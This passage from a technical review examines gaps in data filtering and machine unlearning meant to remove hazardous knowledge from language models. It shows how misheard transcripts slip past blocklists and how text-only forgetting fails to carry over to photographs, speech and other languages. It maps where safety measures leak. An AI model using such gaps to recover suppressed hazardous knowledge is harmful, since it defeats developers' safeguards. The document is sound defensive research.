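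Screening transcripts for quality may not help either. Whisper gives each word a confidence score from 0 to 1, and *WhisBERT* (2023) ranked transcripts by their average score. If the 20 terms scored 0.3 and the other words 0.95, the average would fall by only about 0.003.

#### How a misheard term gets past a blocklist

Suppose a blocklist for sourdough contains three terms: *autolyse*, a rest for the flour and water before the baker adds salt; *levain*, the live starter; and *banneton*, the basket that holds the dough as it rises. A baker says all three in a video, but the blocklist finds no matches in the transcript, which reads "after the auto lease add the van and fold it every half hour then proof it overnight in the banner tin for a good crust".

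A classifier can still use the other words. A simple kind, called naive Bayes, starts with the odds that any document is about bread and multiplies them by a ratio for each word it finds. The ratio is how many times more common the word is in documents about bread than in others. Suppose one document in 1,000 is about bread, and the ratios are 8 for *fold*, 15 for *proof*, 3 for *overnight* and 40 for *crust*:

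odds after reading = (1 ÷ 999) × 8 × 15 × 3 × 40 ≈ 14.4

Odds of 14.4 to 1 are a probability of about 94%, so the classifier would flag the transcript without recognising any of the three terms. The figures are invented. The method tends to be overconfident because it treats each word as independent evidence. A language model used as a classifier can account for how the words fit together.

In the two-stage filter that O'Brien and colleagues built, however, the classifier would never receive this transcript, because nothing in it matched the blocklist. The blocklist may miss the word even if the speaker repeats it, since transcription software is likely to get an unfamiliar word wrong in much the same way every time. Repetition would help if the errors were independent. If Whisper had a 40% chance of getting *levain* wrong each time, a baker who said it ten times would almost certainly get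 at least one correct spelling into the transcript, because the chance of none would be 0.4<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.01%.

A model trained on the transcript might learn little about the word *autolyse*. It could still learn the instructions to fold the dough every half hour and leave it overnight, and give them to a user who asked how to make sourdough.

### Which losses are gaps in a forget set

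Whether missing material matters depends on what the model can learn from its training corpus. These are four examples from the bread documents:

| Material | Text-only model | Vision-language model | Gap in the forget set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet that nobody collected | Never sees it | Never sees it | No |
| Chart that extraction removed | Never sees it | Never sees it | No |
| Transcript with misheard terms | Learns from it | Learns from it | Yes, if the filter or forget set misses it |
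| Diagram that the corpus keeps as an image | Cannot use it | May learn from it | Yes, for the vision-language model |

A developer has no reason to add the spreadsheet or the removed chart to a forget set if the model has never seen their content anywhere else. Doing so could even damage the model's other knowledge, as Kim and colleagues found. The misheard transcript is a gap for both kinds of model. A filter could close it by recognising the context, and a developer using unlearning could add the transcript to the forget set.

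Corpora for vision-language models often keep images in place among the paragraphs of a web page. If a text filter recognises the paragraphs and removes the whole page, the images go too. A diagram is most likely to get through when its page has little text, or when the filter removes paragraphs but leaves images. In a video, a baker may also show how wet the dough should be without saying it, which won't appear in a transcript.

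Better extraction can add text to the training data that earlier extraction lost. Hugging Face compared text-recognition models in May 2025, and a corpus built with newer models could contain charts and tables that FinePDFs lacks. Developers therefore need to rerun their filter whenever they re-extract the documents.

The new text may also be in a form that the blocklist doesn't cover. Chen and colleagues built software that turned photochemistry graphics into 60,103 reaction records, with each molecule written as a SMILES string, a standard notation for chemical structures. A blocklist of chemical names would miss ethanol, for example, because its SMILES string is CCO.

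A vision-language model also learns less from an image that it reads poorly. *RxnExBench* (Sun, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 266 figures from chemistry journals. The figures were chosen partly for their difficulty and averaged 13.4 reactions each. Models were scored by F1, which combines the share of extracted reactions that are correct with the share of all reactions that the model found. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 23% on the most lenient criterion, which ignored details such as solvent and temperature.

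In tests by Chen and colleagues on another set of chemistry graphics, general models found up to 89% of the reactions but wrote no more than 31% of those exactly right. Combining the same models with specialist software for reading molecules raised F1 from at most 28% to between 74% and 82%. A vision-language model trained on the original images might therefore learn which reactions chemists have tried without learning the exact structures. A text-only model trained on the extracted records could learn many of those structures without being trained on any images.

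## Experiments on forgetting across text and images

A user can ask a vision-language model where a singer was born by naming the singer or by attaching a photograph. A developer who uses only text to make the model forget the answer needs the forgetting to carry over to questions asked with the photograph, much as a developer with an English forget set needs it to carry over to Russian. Text-only unlearning has mostly failed to carry over to images for facts about real people and places, but it has done so surprisingly well for harmful requests.

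### How a language model takes in a picture

Most vision-language models have three parts. An image encoder turns a picture into lists of numbers that represent what it shows. A projection layer converts those numbers into the form that the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the converted picture together with the question:

answer = language model(question, projection(encoder(picture)))

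In *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024) reasoned that this design should let text-only unlearning carry over to images. The language model writes the answer whatever the user supplies, so if unlearning stops it from writing the unwanted answer, adding a picture to the request shouldn't matter.

A weakness in the argument is that training on text may change only what the model does after reading particular words. A photograph of a singer doesn't contain the singer's name, so a model that no longer gives the singer's birthplace when it reads the name may still give it when shown the photograph.

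Chakraborty and colleagues tested whether unlearning with text alone reduces unsafe answers to harmful requests that include images. They trained only the language-model part of LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model with 7 billion parameters. The training made harmful answers less likely, taught the model to refuse instead, and penalised any change in its answers to ordinary questions. On two sets of harmful requests with images, the share of unsafe answers fell from 75.7% to 7.5% and from 37.5% to 1.8%. Unlearning with image examples left the shares at 28.5% and 21.0%, and took almost 15 hours of training, compared with just over two for text alone.

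Chakraborty and colleagues concluded that adding images to unlearning took more computation without improving the results. But their text examples covered many kinds of harm, while their image examples came from one small collection of a single kind. When they trained the model simply to refuse a more varied collection of image requests, unsafe answers fell to 7.9% and 6.8%, not far from the results of text unlearning. They accept that the range of harms in a forget set matters much more than whether it includes images.

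### Real people and places, named or pictured

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?*, tested facts instead of harmful requests. Their benchmark, UNLINK-VL, appeared in August 2026 and covers 250 real entities, including people, landmarks, countries, films and albums. They kept only entities that two families of models, Qwen3-VL and Llama 3.2 Vision, could recognise both by name and from either of two photographs. They use one photograph for unlearning and the other for testing, so a model can't do well by forgetting only the picture used for unlearning.

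The facts come from the Wikidata database, and each question has a text version and an image version with the same answer. For example, one text question is about Taylor Swift's place of birth, and the image version shows her photograph and is about the place of birth of the person in it. The forget examples are paired in the same way. The text example is a short passage that names Swift and states that she was born in West Reading, Pennsylvania. The image example adds a photograph and replaces her name with "the person in the picture". Unlearning "on images" in this benchmark therefore means unlearning on images with text.

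Liu and colleagues tried four methods: gradient ascent; NPO; a version of DPO that teaches the model to prefer a false statement to the true one; and refusal training, which teaches it to reply that it doesn't know. They applied each method both by adjusting all the model's weights (full fine-tuning) and by training a small number of added weights (LoRA).

NPO with full fine-tuning removed the most. These are the percentages of questions that Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly:

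| | Target facts, text question | Target facts, image question | Related entities, text question | Related entities, image question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 85.1 | 82.6 | 82.3 | 80.8 |
| After unlearning on text | 49.8 | 71.0 | 67.4 | 68.9 |
| After unlearning on images with text | 62.9 | 45.2 | 69.8 | 66.1 |

After text-only unlearning, the model failed half the text questions about the targets but still answered 71% of the image questions. In one example, it replied that it didn't know exactly where Taylor Swift was born, but answered "West Reading" when the question came with a photograph.

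#### The transfer penalty

The model started with slightly different accuracies on text and image questions, so Liu and colleagues divide each drop in accuracy by the starting accuracy. They then take the relative drop in the form used for unlearning and subtract the relative drop in the other form. The result is the transfer penalty, which would be zero if forgetting carried over completely.

| Unlearning on | Relative fall, same form | Relative fall, other form | Penalty |
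|---|---|---|---|
| Text | (85.1 − 49.8) ÷ 85.1 = 41.48% | (82.6 − 71.0) ÷ 82.6 = 14.04% | 27.4 points |
| Images with text | (82.6 − 45.2) ÷ 82.6 = 45.28% | (85.1 − 62.9) ÷ 85.1 = 26.09% | 19.2 points |

Across all eight combinations of method and fine-tuning, the penalty averaged 21.2 points for text-only unlearning and 12.2 points for unlearning on images with text, and it was larger for text-only unlearning in every combination. Liu and colleagues tested the larger Qwen3-VL-32B only with LoRA. Its penalties were 14.0 to 16.2 points for text-only unlearning and 6.3 to 10.3 points for unlearning on images with text.

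Dividing by the starting accuracy doesn't correct for general damage to the model. The last two columns of the accuracy table suggest that this damage, rather than forgetting of the target facts in particular, explains nearly all of the apparent transfer from text to images. Text-only NPO lowered accuracy on image questions by 11.6 points for the targets and by 11.9 points for related entities that the model was supposed to remember. The targets lost at most 2.6 points more than the related entities in any of the eight combinations.

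Some forgetting carried over from images to text. Applying NPO to images with accompanying text lowered accuracy on text questions by 22.2 points for the targets and 12.5 for related entities. The text probably helped, because the image examples state the fact in words and leave out only the name.

UNLINK-VL tests knowledge from pretraining, so there is no retain-only reference model for comparison. Half of the target facts survived even in the form used for unlearning. That is too many to explain by guessing, although a model could guess some of the answers, such as the country where a famous building stands. The model still answered 53% of text questions that combined two facts about a target, down from 70%.

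*PULSE* (2025) found a similar gap after unlearning on questions with images. Accuracy fell from 78.0% to 9.6% on the image questions, but only from 76.8% to 35.2% on text versions. The paper suggests that unlearning may merely "break the alignment between image and knowledge", so that the model no longer connects the picture with what it knows about the person.

### Whether the model learned from text or pictures

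Liu and colleagues couldn't tell whether Qwen had learned a given fact from text, captioned images or both. Wen, Huang and colleagues (2025) controlled the source of each fact in *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models* by inventing 100 people. They taught Gemma 3 4B to name each person either from pictures or from written descriptions of the person's appearance, then tested it with new pictures and descriptions.

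Knowledge moved more easily from pictures to text than from text to pictures. In one set of runs, models that learned from pictures named every person from a new picture and 62% to 68% of them from a description. Models that learned from descriptions named everyone from a new description but only about 36% from a picture. Larger versions of Gemma learned more in both forms, but a similar proportion carried over from one form to the other.

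Gradient ascent damaged the models too much to be useful, so Wen and colleagues made them unlearn the names by training them further with wrong ones. When this training used the same form the model had learned from, either pictures or descriptions, accuracy fell by about the same proportion on both. When it used the other form, accuracy fell unevenly. A model that had learned people from pictures and unlearned them from descriptions mostly stopped recognising the descriptions, but still recognised the pictures almost as well as before.

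This resembles the experiments with languages, where unlearning worked best in the language used to teach the model. It also suggests that a vision-language model could learn something from diagrams and keep most of it after unlearning with prose.

But it doesn't explain UNLINK-VL. Qwen probably learned most birthplaces and release dates from text, so by Wen and colleagues' rule text-only unlearning should have carried over to photographs. The role of the name may be one reason it didn't. The name was the answer in the experiment with invented people, but in UNLINK-VL it was the cue, and the image questions left it out. If the model had mainly learned to withhold facts when a certain name appeared, removing the name would bring the facts back. The spelling of names may similarly affect transfer between languages.

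### Harmful requests

In July 2026, Balaji, Ren and colleagues reported the opposite asymmetry in *One Modality to Forget Them All*. They used much the same training as Chakraborty and colleagues, but tested both directions on three models that take in pictures differently. LLaVA-1.5 uses a small projection layer to place the picture beside the words. InstructBLIP first compresses the picture into 32 tokens. IDEFICS feeds information from the picture into the language model at many layers.

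The percentages below are the share of responses that Llama Guard 4, an automatic safety classifier, judged unsafe:

| Model | Text unlearning, image test: before | After | Image unlearning, text test: before | After | After, with CrossInf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 33.8% | 0.4% | 36.1% | 13.9% | 1.4% |
| InstructBLIP | 12.4% | 0.0% | 15.3% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| IDEFICS | 0.3% | 0.0% | 31.9% | 9.7% | 0.0% |

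For LLaVA, text unlearning removed nearly all unsafe responses to images, while image unlearning left more than a third of the unsafe responses to text. The IDEFICS result for images is not very informative because the classifier found almost no unsafe responses before unlearning. By a cruder measure, which counts every response without a standard refusal phrase as unsafe, the rate of unsafe responses from IDEFICS fell from 92.6% to zero.

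The two directions are not a matched comparison, because Balaji and colleagues used different forget sets and very different tests for them. The image test had 500 pictures of written text. The text test had 72 prompts on 12 topics, some direct and some indirect, so the 13.9% for LLaVA is ten responses. The protection was also shallow, since many of the suppressed responses returned when the form of the input changed.

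Llama Guard probably makes all the results look better than they are. Three people labelled a sample of the responses, and Llama Guard had caught only 51% of those they considered unsafe. Among responses produced after unlearning, it had caught about a quarter of the unsafe ones.

Balaji and colleagues attribute the differences between models to how each one joins pictures to language. They say InstructBLIP's narrow channel ties the two closely together, while LLaVA can develop separate ways of handling each. Three models is a small sample for this conclusion, and the results vary between runs. When they repeated the recipe in another experiment, 1.4% of IDEFICS's responses to text were unsafe, compared with 9.7% in the first. LLaVA's rate changed less, from 13.9% to 16.7%. The second experiment also showed that changing only the image encoder or the projection layer never made the models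 safer on text. The language model had to change, as Chakraborty and colleagues had assumed.

#### CrossInf

Balaji and colleagues designed CrossInf to remedy incomplete transfer. It divides the language model into blocks, such as one part of the attention mechanism in one layer, and uses influence functions to estimate how strongly unlearning in each block would affect the other kind of input. It applies ordinary unlearning only to the top-scoring half of the blocks in LLaVA and the top 30% in the other two models. The scoring adds 4% to 9% to the training time.

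After image unlearning with CrossInf, unsafe responses to text fell to 1.4% in LLaVA (one of 72 responses) and to zero in the other models. LLaVA's accuracy on ordinary questions about pictures hardly changed. CrossInf also reduced vulnerability to changes in the form of the input.

These results are promising but probably somewhat optimistic. Balaji and colleagues tried several selection sizes and report the best one for each model, apparently judged on the same test prompts. For IDEFICS, the improvement is about as large as the difference between two runs of the ordinary method. With CrossInf, the share of LLaVA's responses without a refusal phrase rose slightly, from 40.3% to 43.1%, because LLaVA often repeated the question or wrote the same sentence over and over. These responses are harmless, but they point to a degraded model rather than a clean removal.

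CrossInf needs about 50 examples in the other form to score the blocks, though it never trains on any. A developer with no image examples couldn't use it to extend text unlearning to images.

### Why the asymmetries point in opposite directions

UNLINK-VL measures whether a model can recall a fact about something in a picture, while Balaji and colleagues measure whether it complies with a harmful request. A model only has to recognise the kind of request to refuse it, and the same refusal works for every such request. Answering a question about a photograph requires the model to identify who or what it shows and then retrieve a particular fact, and text-only unlearning can leave both steps intact.

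That can't be the whole explanation, because UNLINK-VL included refusal training. Text-only refusal training with full fine-tuning carried over only partly to images. It lowered Qwen's accuracy from 85.1% to 52.9% on text questions, but only from 82.6% to 72.6% on image questions.

The content of the images probably matters as much. Balaji and colleagues tested the model on images of written words, which, once read, are close to the text it was trained to refuse, whereas a photograph of a singer contains no such words. In the other direction, from images to text, UNLINK-VL's image examples stated the same facts that its text questions tested, while Balaji and colleagues drew their image examples and text prompts from separate sources.

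The internal measurements for LLaVA fit this account. After text unlearning, its representations of harmful images were almost unchanged (a similarity of 0.95, where 1 means no change), yet the model had almost stopped complying. The change must have been close to the output, where it could affect any request that the model represented as harmful.

The experiments also used different models and, mostly, different unlearning methods. Nobody seems to have run both tests on the same model, which would be the simplest way to find out how much the architecture contributes.

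Yao, Zhang and colleagues made a cleaner comparison for harmful requests in *Words Before Pixels* (November 2026). They prepared each example in one set of unsafe image requests as an image alone, as text with a description in place of the image, and as both together. They then applied NPO to LLaVA-1.5 and tested the model on new unsafe requests that included images.

| Forget examples | Unsafe requests rejected or answered irrelevantly | Safe requests rejected or answered irrelevantly |
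|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7% | 10.6% |
| 341 image only | 35.5% | 21.5% |
| 1,000 image with text | 35.3% | 15.9% |
| 1,000 text only | 58.8% | 26.0% |
| 500 image with text and 1,000 text only | 97.5% | 35.1% |

Unlearning with text alone worked better than with images and text, even though the test requests contained images. This supports Balaji and colleagues' finding that text is a good way to suppress harmful responses. The advantage is uncertain, though, because when Yao and colleagues also converted the retain set to text in separate runs, text-only unlearning scored 46.3%, compared with 46.0% for images with text.

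Mixtures did much better in both sets of runs. The mixture in the table had the most examples, which may account for part of its lead. The later runs kept the number of examples the same, and converting half of them to text raised the score to 97.6%, but only when Yao and colleagues chose the examples whose training signal depended most on the image. The model then also rejected or failed to answer about 30% of safe requests.

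### Diagrams and tables

Yao and colleagues caution that their findings apply mainly to things that language can easily express. In a hazardous diagram, the labels and quantities might fit that description, but the way the components connect would not.

UNLINK-VL measures knowledge rather than willingness to help, so it is closer to the case of a developer who wants a model to forget what it learned from a diagram or table. Balaji and colleagues' requests are closer in subject, but a model can refuse a request and still have the knowledge. If a user uploads the diagram and asks for an explanation, the developer depends on refusal, because unlearning can't remove information that is in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could likewise still use facts that a prompt supplied.

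Neither experiment comes very close to the case of a diagram or table, which contains the knowledge itself. In UNLINK-VL, the photograph only identifies the person the question is about, and their birthplace isn't in the picture.

No published study appears to have tested whether a model can forget a hazardous procedure that it learned from a diagram or table. *Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio* (Sarwar, Roy Dipta et al., 2026) lists the main benchmarks, most of which concern private identities, artistic styles or recognisable concepts. The survey does not cover tabular data. The benchmark closest to this question is *SafeEraser* (2025), which has about 3,000 images and 28,800 question-and-answer pairs in six categories of harm. It measures harmful responses to questions about images, not whether a model still knows what it learned from a figure after unlearning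 on text. *From Learning to Unlearning* (2025) introduces a biomedical benchmark, but it tests whether models forget patients' private details and incorrect medical facts.

Researchers could run a harmless version with invented bread recipes. They would teach a vision-language model the quantities only from labelled diagrams, check that it had read them correctly, and use a prose forget set to make it unlearn them. They would then ask about each loaf in writing and with a photograph that shows no numbers, because the model could read the answer from the original diagram.

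### Speech

Some models take in recorded speech directly, without a transcript, so they could learn from the sound of a lecture. *Machine Unlearning for Speech Question Answering in Large Audio-Language Models* (Liu, September 2026) tested unlearning in one such model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. The model learned private details, such as phone numbers, and harmless preferences of about 800 fictitious people. Synthetic voices spoke the training questions, and the answers were written. The test repeated the questions in voices the model had not heard.

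Before unlearning, the model revealed the private detail in 49.4% of its answers. Gradient ascent on the spoken questions reduced this to 9.7%, while accuracy on the harmless questions fell only from 65.3% to 62.1%. A model that had never learned the private details gave the right answer 0.7% of the time, so residual access was (9.7 − 0.7) ÷ (49.4 − 0.7), or about 18%. Further training reduced the leak rate to 1.0% but cut accuracy on the harmless questions to 37.0%.

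The forgetting held for new voices, but Liu trained and tested the model only on spoken questions. A user might still get the phone number by typing the question. Sarwar and colleagues say unlearning has been studied comparatively little in audio and video, and the audio benchmark they list covers removing individual speakers, not what they say. No one has yet tested whether a text forget set can remove something a model learned from a recording.

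## What wider coverage would require

A developer who wants an English forget set to cover other languages can translate it, choose a few languages in which unlearning also affects the rest, or change which part of the model is edited during unlearning. A developer who filters training data has to find the documents to remove, or train the model so that any missed documents affect it less. Researchers have tested most of these methods on invented facts, school subjects or children's stories.

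### Translating the forget set

Skow and colleagues applied SimNPO to the nine models they had taught invented facts in six languages, using forget sets in English alone, in three languages and in all six. The three-language row shows the best combination of languages for each model, which they chose afterwards with a limit on damage to other facts.

| Languages in the forget set | Answers that disclose the whole fact | Unreadable answers | Fall in the probability of facts to keep |
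|---|---|---|---|
| English | 55.3% | 3.1% | 0.129 |
| Best three | 19.6% | 12.9% | 0.105 |
| All six | 13.7% | 16.9% | 0.130 |

Covering every language removed far more than covering English alone. Skow and colleagues argue that it also does more damage to unrelated abilities, but the table gives little support for this. The damage to facts the model should keep was the same in the first and last rows. Unreadable answers became five times as common, but these were answers about the forgotten facts, where they matter less to a developer.

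The extra computation is small. The six-language runs needed only 75 to 125 training updates. Choi and colleagues also showed that drawing a language at random for each example makes unlearning in ten languages take about as long as in one. Random drawing weakens the forgetting somewhat. In their largest BLOOM model, memorisation accuracy in low-resource languages fell from 27.2% to 17.0% with random drawing, and to 9.2% when they unlearned one language at a time.

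Translation costs much more. The WMDP biology set has 24,453 papers. If each has 5,000 words, the total is about 122 million words, and one translator working at 2,500 words a day would need about 49,000 working days per language. In *Thesis Proposal*, Bronec and Helcl (2026) plan a multilingual unlearning dataset that people will check. They expect to afford about 1,000 samples per language for an initial group of languages that includes Czech, Slovak, Norwegian and Greek.

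Machine translation is affordable, but its quality is hard to verify in the languages where it is most likely to be poor. Skow and colleagues compared nine language models with NLLB, a dedicated translation system from Meta. GPT-5.4, which they used as the judge, rated GPT-5.2's translations above NLLB's 94.8% of the time across 40 languages. Both GPT models come from OpenAI, and Skow and colleagues note that beating NLLB doesn't make a translation good. They also had NLLB translate the text back into English, but a bad result could come from an error in either translation. Hwang and colleagues checked the translations in μ²-Bench in a similar way, with people comparing the English versions, and acknowledge that native speakers might have caught more errors.

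A fluent translation can still change what a question asks. For example, Shao and colleagues note that a translator may turn "which city" into a general "where", which makes a country or a venue an acceptable answer. They gave their translation model the English question and a structured record of the fact it asks about, then checked the translations in three stages.

Technical vocabulary is also hard to cover, because a translator usually picks one term where speakers use several. A Russian baker may call *levain* закваска, the ordinary word for a starter, or левен, a borrowing from French. If a forget set uses only one of them, the model may still recall the fact when prompted with the other, much as forgetting in romanised Hindi failed to carry over to Devanagari.

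Even a perfect translation contains only what is in the English documents. If a Russian page describes a way of shaping loaves that no English page mentions, translating every English page into Russian will not add that method to the forget set. The developer has to find the Russian page or prompt the model to generate a description of it.

### Choosing a few languages with COVER

Skow and colleagues designed COVER for a developer who can obtain forget examples in only a few languages. The developer translates harmless questions into every candidate language, and COVER uses them to select the languages from which forgetting is likely to spread to the rest.

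COVER first measures how similarly the model represents the same question in two languages. It compares the activations at the end of the question, averaged over the model's layers. Suppose an English question has a similarity of 0.85 to its Russian translation and 0.70 to the most similar unrelated Russian question. COVER subtracts the second figure because unrelated questions can also have similar activations, which gives a margin of 0.85 − 0.70 = 0.15. The average margin over all the questions, *M*<sub>s→t</sub>, estimates how well forgetting in a source language *s* will transfer to a target language *t*.

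The fixed-coverage version then scores each possible set *S* of source languages:

*F*(*S*) = average, over the languages *t* outside *S*, of the largest *M*<sub>s→t</sub> for any *s* in *S*

Each language outside the set therefore counts only its best link to a language inside it. With these invented margins, suppose the developer can afford two languages:

| Source | English | German | Spanish | Hindi | Nepali | Average |
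|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | – | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.268 |
| German | 0.42 | – | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.250 |
| Spanish | 0.40 | 0.36 | – | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.240 |
| Hindi | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.12 | – | 0.38 | 0.195 |
| Nepali | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.34 | – | 0.153 |

English and German have the highest averages. Together they cover Spanish at 0.40, Hindi at 0.15 and Nepali at 0.10, for a mean score of 0.217. English and Hindi cover German at 0.42, Spanish at 0.40 and Nepali at 0.38, for a mean score of 0.400, the highest of the ten possible pairs. Hindi is a weak source on average, but it covers Nepali much better than English does.

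A second version of COVER learns its scoring rule from 180 earlier unlearning results. It accounts for average coverage, coverage of the worst-covered language, and whether a language has more than one good link.

#### How much it helped

Skow and colleagues tested COVER on two new sets of invented facts, A and B. The models had learned the facts in six languages. COVER selected three for unlearning, and the table compares residual access in the other three with the average over all 20 possible choices of three languages.

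| Model and fact set | Average choice | COVER | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Aya, A | 39.2% | 28.5% | 27.3% |
| Tiny Aya, B | 36.6% | 26.7% | 26.9% |
| Qwen3, A | 49.9% | 43.2% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3, B | 47.1% | 40.9% | 13.0% |
| Llama 3.2, A | 48.7% | 44.9% | 7.8% |
| Llama 3.2, B | 49.9% | 42.4% | 15.0% |

COVER beat the average choice in every row but left 27% to 45% of the original gain accessible. The first Llama result is also unreliable, because its reduction of 3.8 percentage points had a standard deviation of 6.9 over five training orders. For that model and fact set, reusing the three languages that had worked best for an earlier set of facts gave a reduction of 11.3 points. This requires trying all 20 combinations on the earlier facts, but a developer who expects many requests might find that worthwhile.

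For Tiny Aya and Qwen3, the learned rule chose the same languages as the simple formula. On a set of documents from another benchmark, the learned rule reduced residual access by 21.3%, compared with 3.9% for the formula. That comparison covers one model, one set of documents and two training runs.

The benefit in the models' written answers was a few percentage points. With COVER's languages, 25% to 26% of answers across all six languages disclosed the whole fact, compared with 27% to 29% with three randomly chosen combinations.

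COVER's small advantage on human-translated news documents shrank further, to 2.0% for Tiny Aya and 0.9% for Qwen3, when the test began mid-document instead of at the start. Tiny Aya's continuations of documents it should have kept also matched the originals less closely, by 5.6 points on a 100-point text-similarity scale.

Choosing languages more carefully can't close the gap completely. When Skow and colleagues tried all 20 combinations of three languages on the original facts, the best left 14% to 31% less residual access than the average. Adding a fourth or fifth language might therefore help a developer more than choosing a better three.

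### Editing layers that languages share

In experiments with school chemistry, Li and colleagues found that unlearning near the start of the model damaged its ability in other languages, while unlearning near the end removed little. Their method, MUTE, searches for a layer in between where the language of a question matters least.

MUTE gives each layer two scores. Centred kernel alignment is high when the layer arranges the same questions in a similar pattern across languages. Language-specificity is low when sentences in one language are no more alike than sentences in different languages. MUTE keeps the layers whose alignment is above the model's average and whose language-specificity is below a limit. In Llama 3.1, which has 32 layers, this selected layers 8 to 23. For RMU and SimNPO, the researchers froze every layer except layer 9. The limit depends on a multiplier between 1.5 and 4.5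 that they set separately for each model, so the procedure still needs some tuning.

They again unlearned chemistry in English, Spanish and Portuguese. These are Llama's averages over those three and the four held-out languages:

| Method | Layer | Chemistry | History and law |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74.9% | 59.1% |
| RMU | 2 | 1.0% | 21.9% |
| RMU | 9 | 1.3% | 54.7% |
| RMU | 30 | 74.0% | 59.1% |
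| SimNPO | Near the start | 0.7% | 55.3% |
| SimNPO | 9 | 0.0% | 58.6% |
| SimNPO | 30 | 68.9% | 58.1% |

For RMU, the choice of layer determined whether the model stayed usable or was badly damaged. For SimNPO, an early layer worked almost as well as layer 9, which suggests that the unlearning method also matters. Using German, French and Italian for unlearning instead gave similar results, so success did not depend on including English.

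The results were weaker elsewhere. In Qwen2.5, RMU at the selected layer left chemistry accuracy at 15.8%. A third method, SLUG, which makes one large change to a layer, left Llama with 35.4% accuracy in chemistry and only 31.4% in history and law.

Accuracy is also an odd measure of chemistry knowledge. Before fine-tuning on these questions, Llama scored only 12% on the English chemistry questions and 5% on history and law, below the 25% expected from guessing. Llama certainly had more knowledge than those scores reflect, so the test must partly measure whether the model answers in the expected form. MUTE may have removed a learned habit of answering chemistry questions along with some of the knowledge. If so, the habit was specific to chemistry, since scores on history and law largely held up. Fine-tuning a model only on the history and law questions would show what chemistry score to expect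 from complete removal.

Li and colleagues also looked for the correct answers in the model's intermediate layers. After they applied RMU at a middle layer, the probability of the correct English chemistry answer in those layers fell from 29.4% to 1.5%. They take this as evidence of genuine removal. But their technique finds only answers that a standard readout can decode, and RMU works by scrambling activations, so it could hide an answer from the readout without removing it. Xiang and colleagues recovered forgotten facts by adjusting activations, and trying that here would be a harder test.

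MUTE could still save a developer much of the work of translating hazardous material, because choosing the layer requires only ordinary text in several languages. Llama supports all four held-out languages well, and three of them use the Latin alphabet. A test in Swahili or Thai would better show how widely the method works across languages.

### LingTea on μ²-Bench

LingTea, from Choi and colleagues, uses gradient ascent on the forget set and changes how the model preserves everything else. The usual way is to keep the model's predictions on the retain set close to those of the original. This is poor guidance in a language that the original model handles badly, so LingTea mixes it with ordinary training on the text itself:

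retain loss = κ × (distance from the original model's predictions) + (1 − κ) × (ordinary training loss)

Here κ is the average probability that the original model gives to the words of the retain text. If κ is 0.7 for an English sentence, most of the weight goes to staying close to the original model, whereas if it is 0.2 for a Swahili sentence, most goes to learning from the sentence.

Hwang and colleagues compared LingTea with the three ordinary methods on seven measures in 12 settings. It came first in 58 of the 84 comparisons in the languages used for unlearning and in 72 of the 84 in held-out languages. These rankings hide how little some of the models forgot. The table shows the percentage of questions about the forgotten people that models answered correctly before and after LingTea:

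| Model | Scripts used for unlearning | Share of people to forget | Unlearning languages | Held-out languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Latin | 1% | 100 → 91.9 | 76.9 → 73.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Latin | 5% | 100 → 94.1 | 79.4 → 71.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Other | 5% | 100 → 97.5 | 79.1 → 75.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Latin | 3% | 100 → 35.0 | 41.0 → 15.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Other | 3% | 99.8 → 5.4 | 26.9 → 4.6 |

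In these Gemma settings, LingTea failed in the languages it trained on, so there was little forgetting to transfer to other languages. The benchmark's limit on damage to facts about other people explains part of this. In Qwen2.5, the same limit allowed much more forgetting, which spread to held-out languages.

Probability scores made unlearning in Gemma look more successful. In the first row, the average probability of the correct answer in the unlearning languages fell from almost 100% to 45%, but the model still answered 92% of the questions correctly. In one example, a model had become less likely to write the English word "wolves" but still gave the fact by ending its English answer with the Spanish word, *lobos*.

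### Finding documents in other languages and formats

A filter that works in many languages usually relies on a multilingual encoder, a model that turns text into lists of numbers and gives translations similar lists. A developer trains a small classifier on the lists for English examples and hopes it will also recognise similar pages in Russian. This removes the need for a blocklist in every language, but the filter works only as well in Russian as the encoder does.

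A developer can translate each document into English and run the existing filter, but this becomes very expensive for hundreds of millions of pages. Alternatively, the developer can translate the classifier's training examples once into each language. O'Brien and colleagues trained their classifier on 67,517 positive examples, so covering 20 languages would require about 1.35 million translations, mostly of short texts or chunks. The classifier would then learn the translator's choice of words and might still miss slang, borrowed terms and local abbreviations. Adding even a few hundred documents originally written in each language would expose it to those.

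No published study seems to have measured how far a filter for hazardous knowledge loses accuracy outside English. The closest evidence comes from reading tests. Skow and colleagues gave the same four-option reading questions in 46 languages to the three small models they used:

| Language | Tiny Aya | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 74.4% | 91.4% | 83.6% |
| Chinese | 67.9% | 90.0% | 70.7% |
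| Russian | 71.2% | 85.0% | 70.1% |
| Hindi | 57.9% | 71.8% | 41.8% |
| Swahili | 61.8% | 43.8% | 36.9% |
| Hausa | 50.1% | 28.1% | 30.1% |

Recognising a subject is easier than answering questions about a passage, so a classifier's accuracy would probably fall less. But a classifier built on Qwen3 4B would get little useful information from the model about Hausa text, since the model barely beats guessing on such questions in Hausa. Tiny Aya is much worse than Qwen3 at reading English but much better at reading Hausa, so a developer might need different models for different languages.

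A single threshold can also produce very different recall in different languages. Suppose a classifier flags documents that score above 0.5 and finds 98% of the relevant English pages. If relevant Russian pages tend to score lower, the same threshold might find only 70% of them. Lowering the Russian threshold could bring recall back to 98%, but it would also flag more irrelevant pages, and the developer needs labelled Russian pages to set it correctly. Removing a fixed share of documents in each language, as the developers of Apertus did, doesn't show how much the filter misses.

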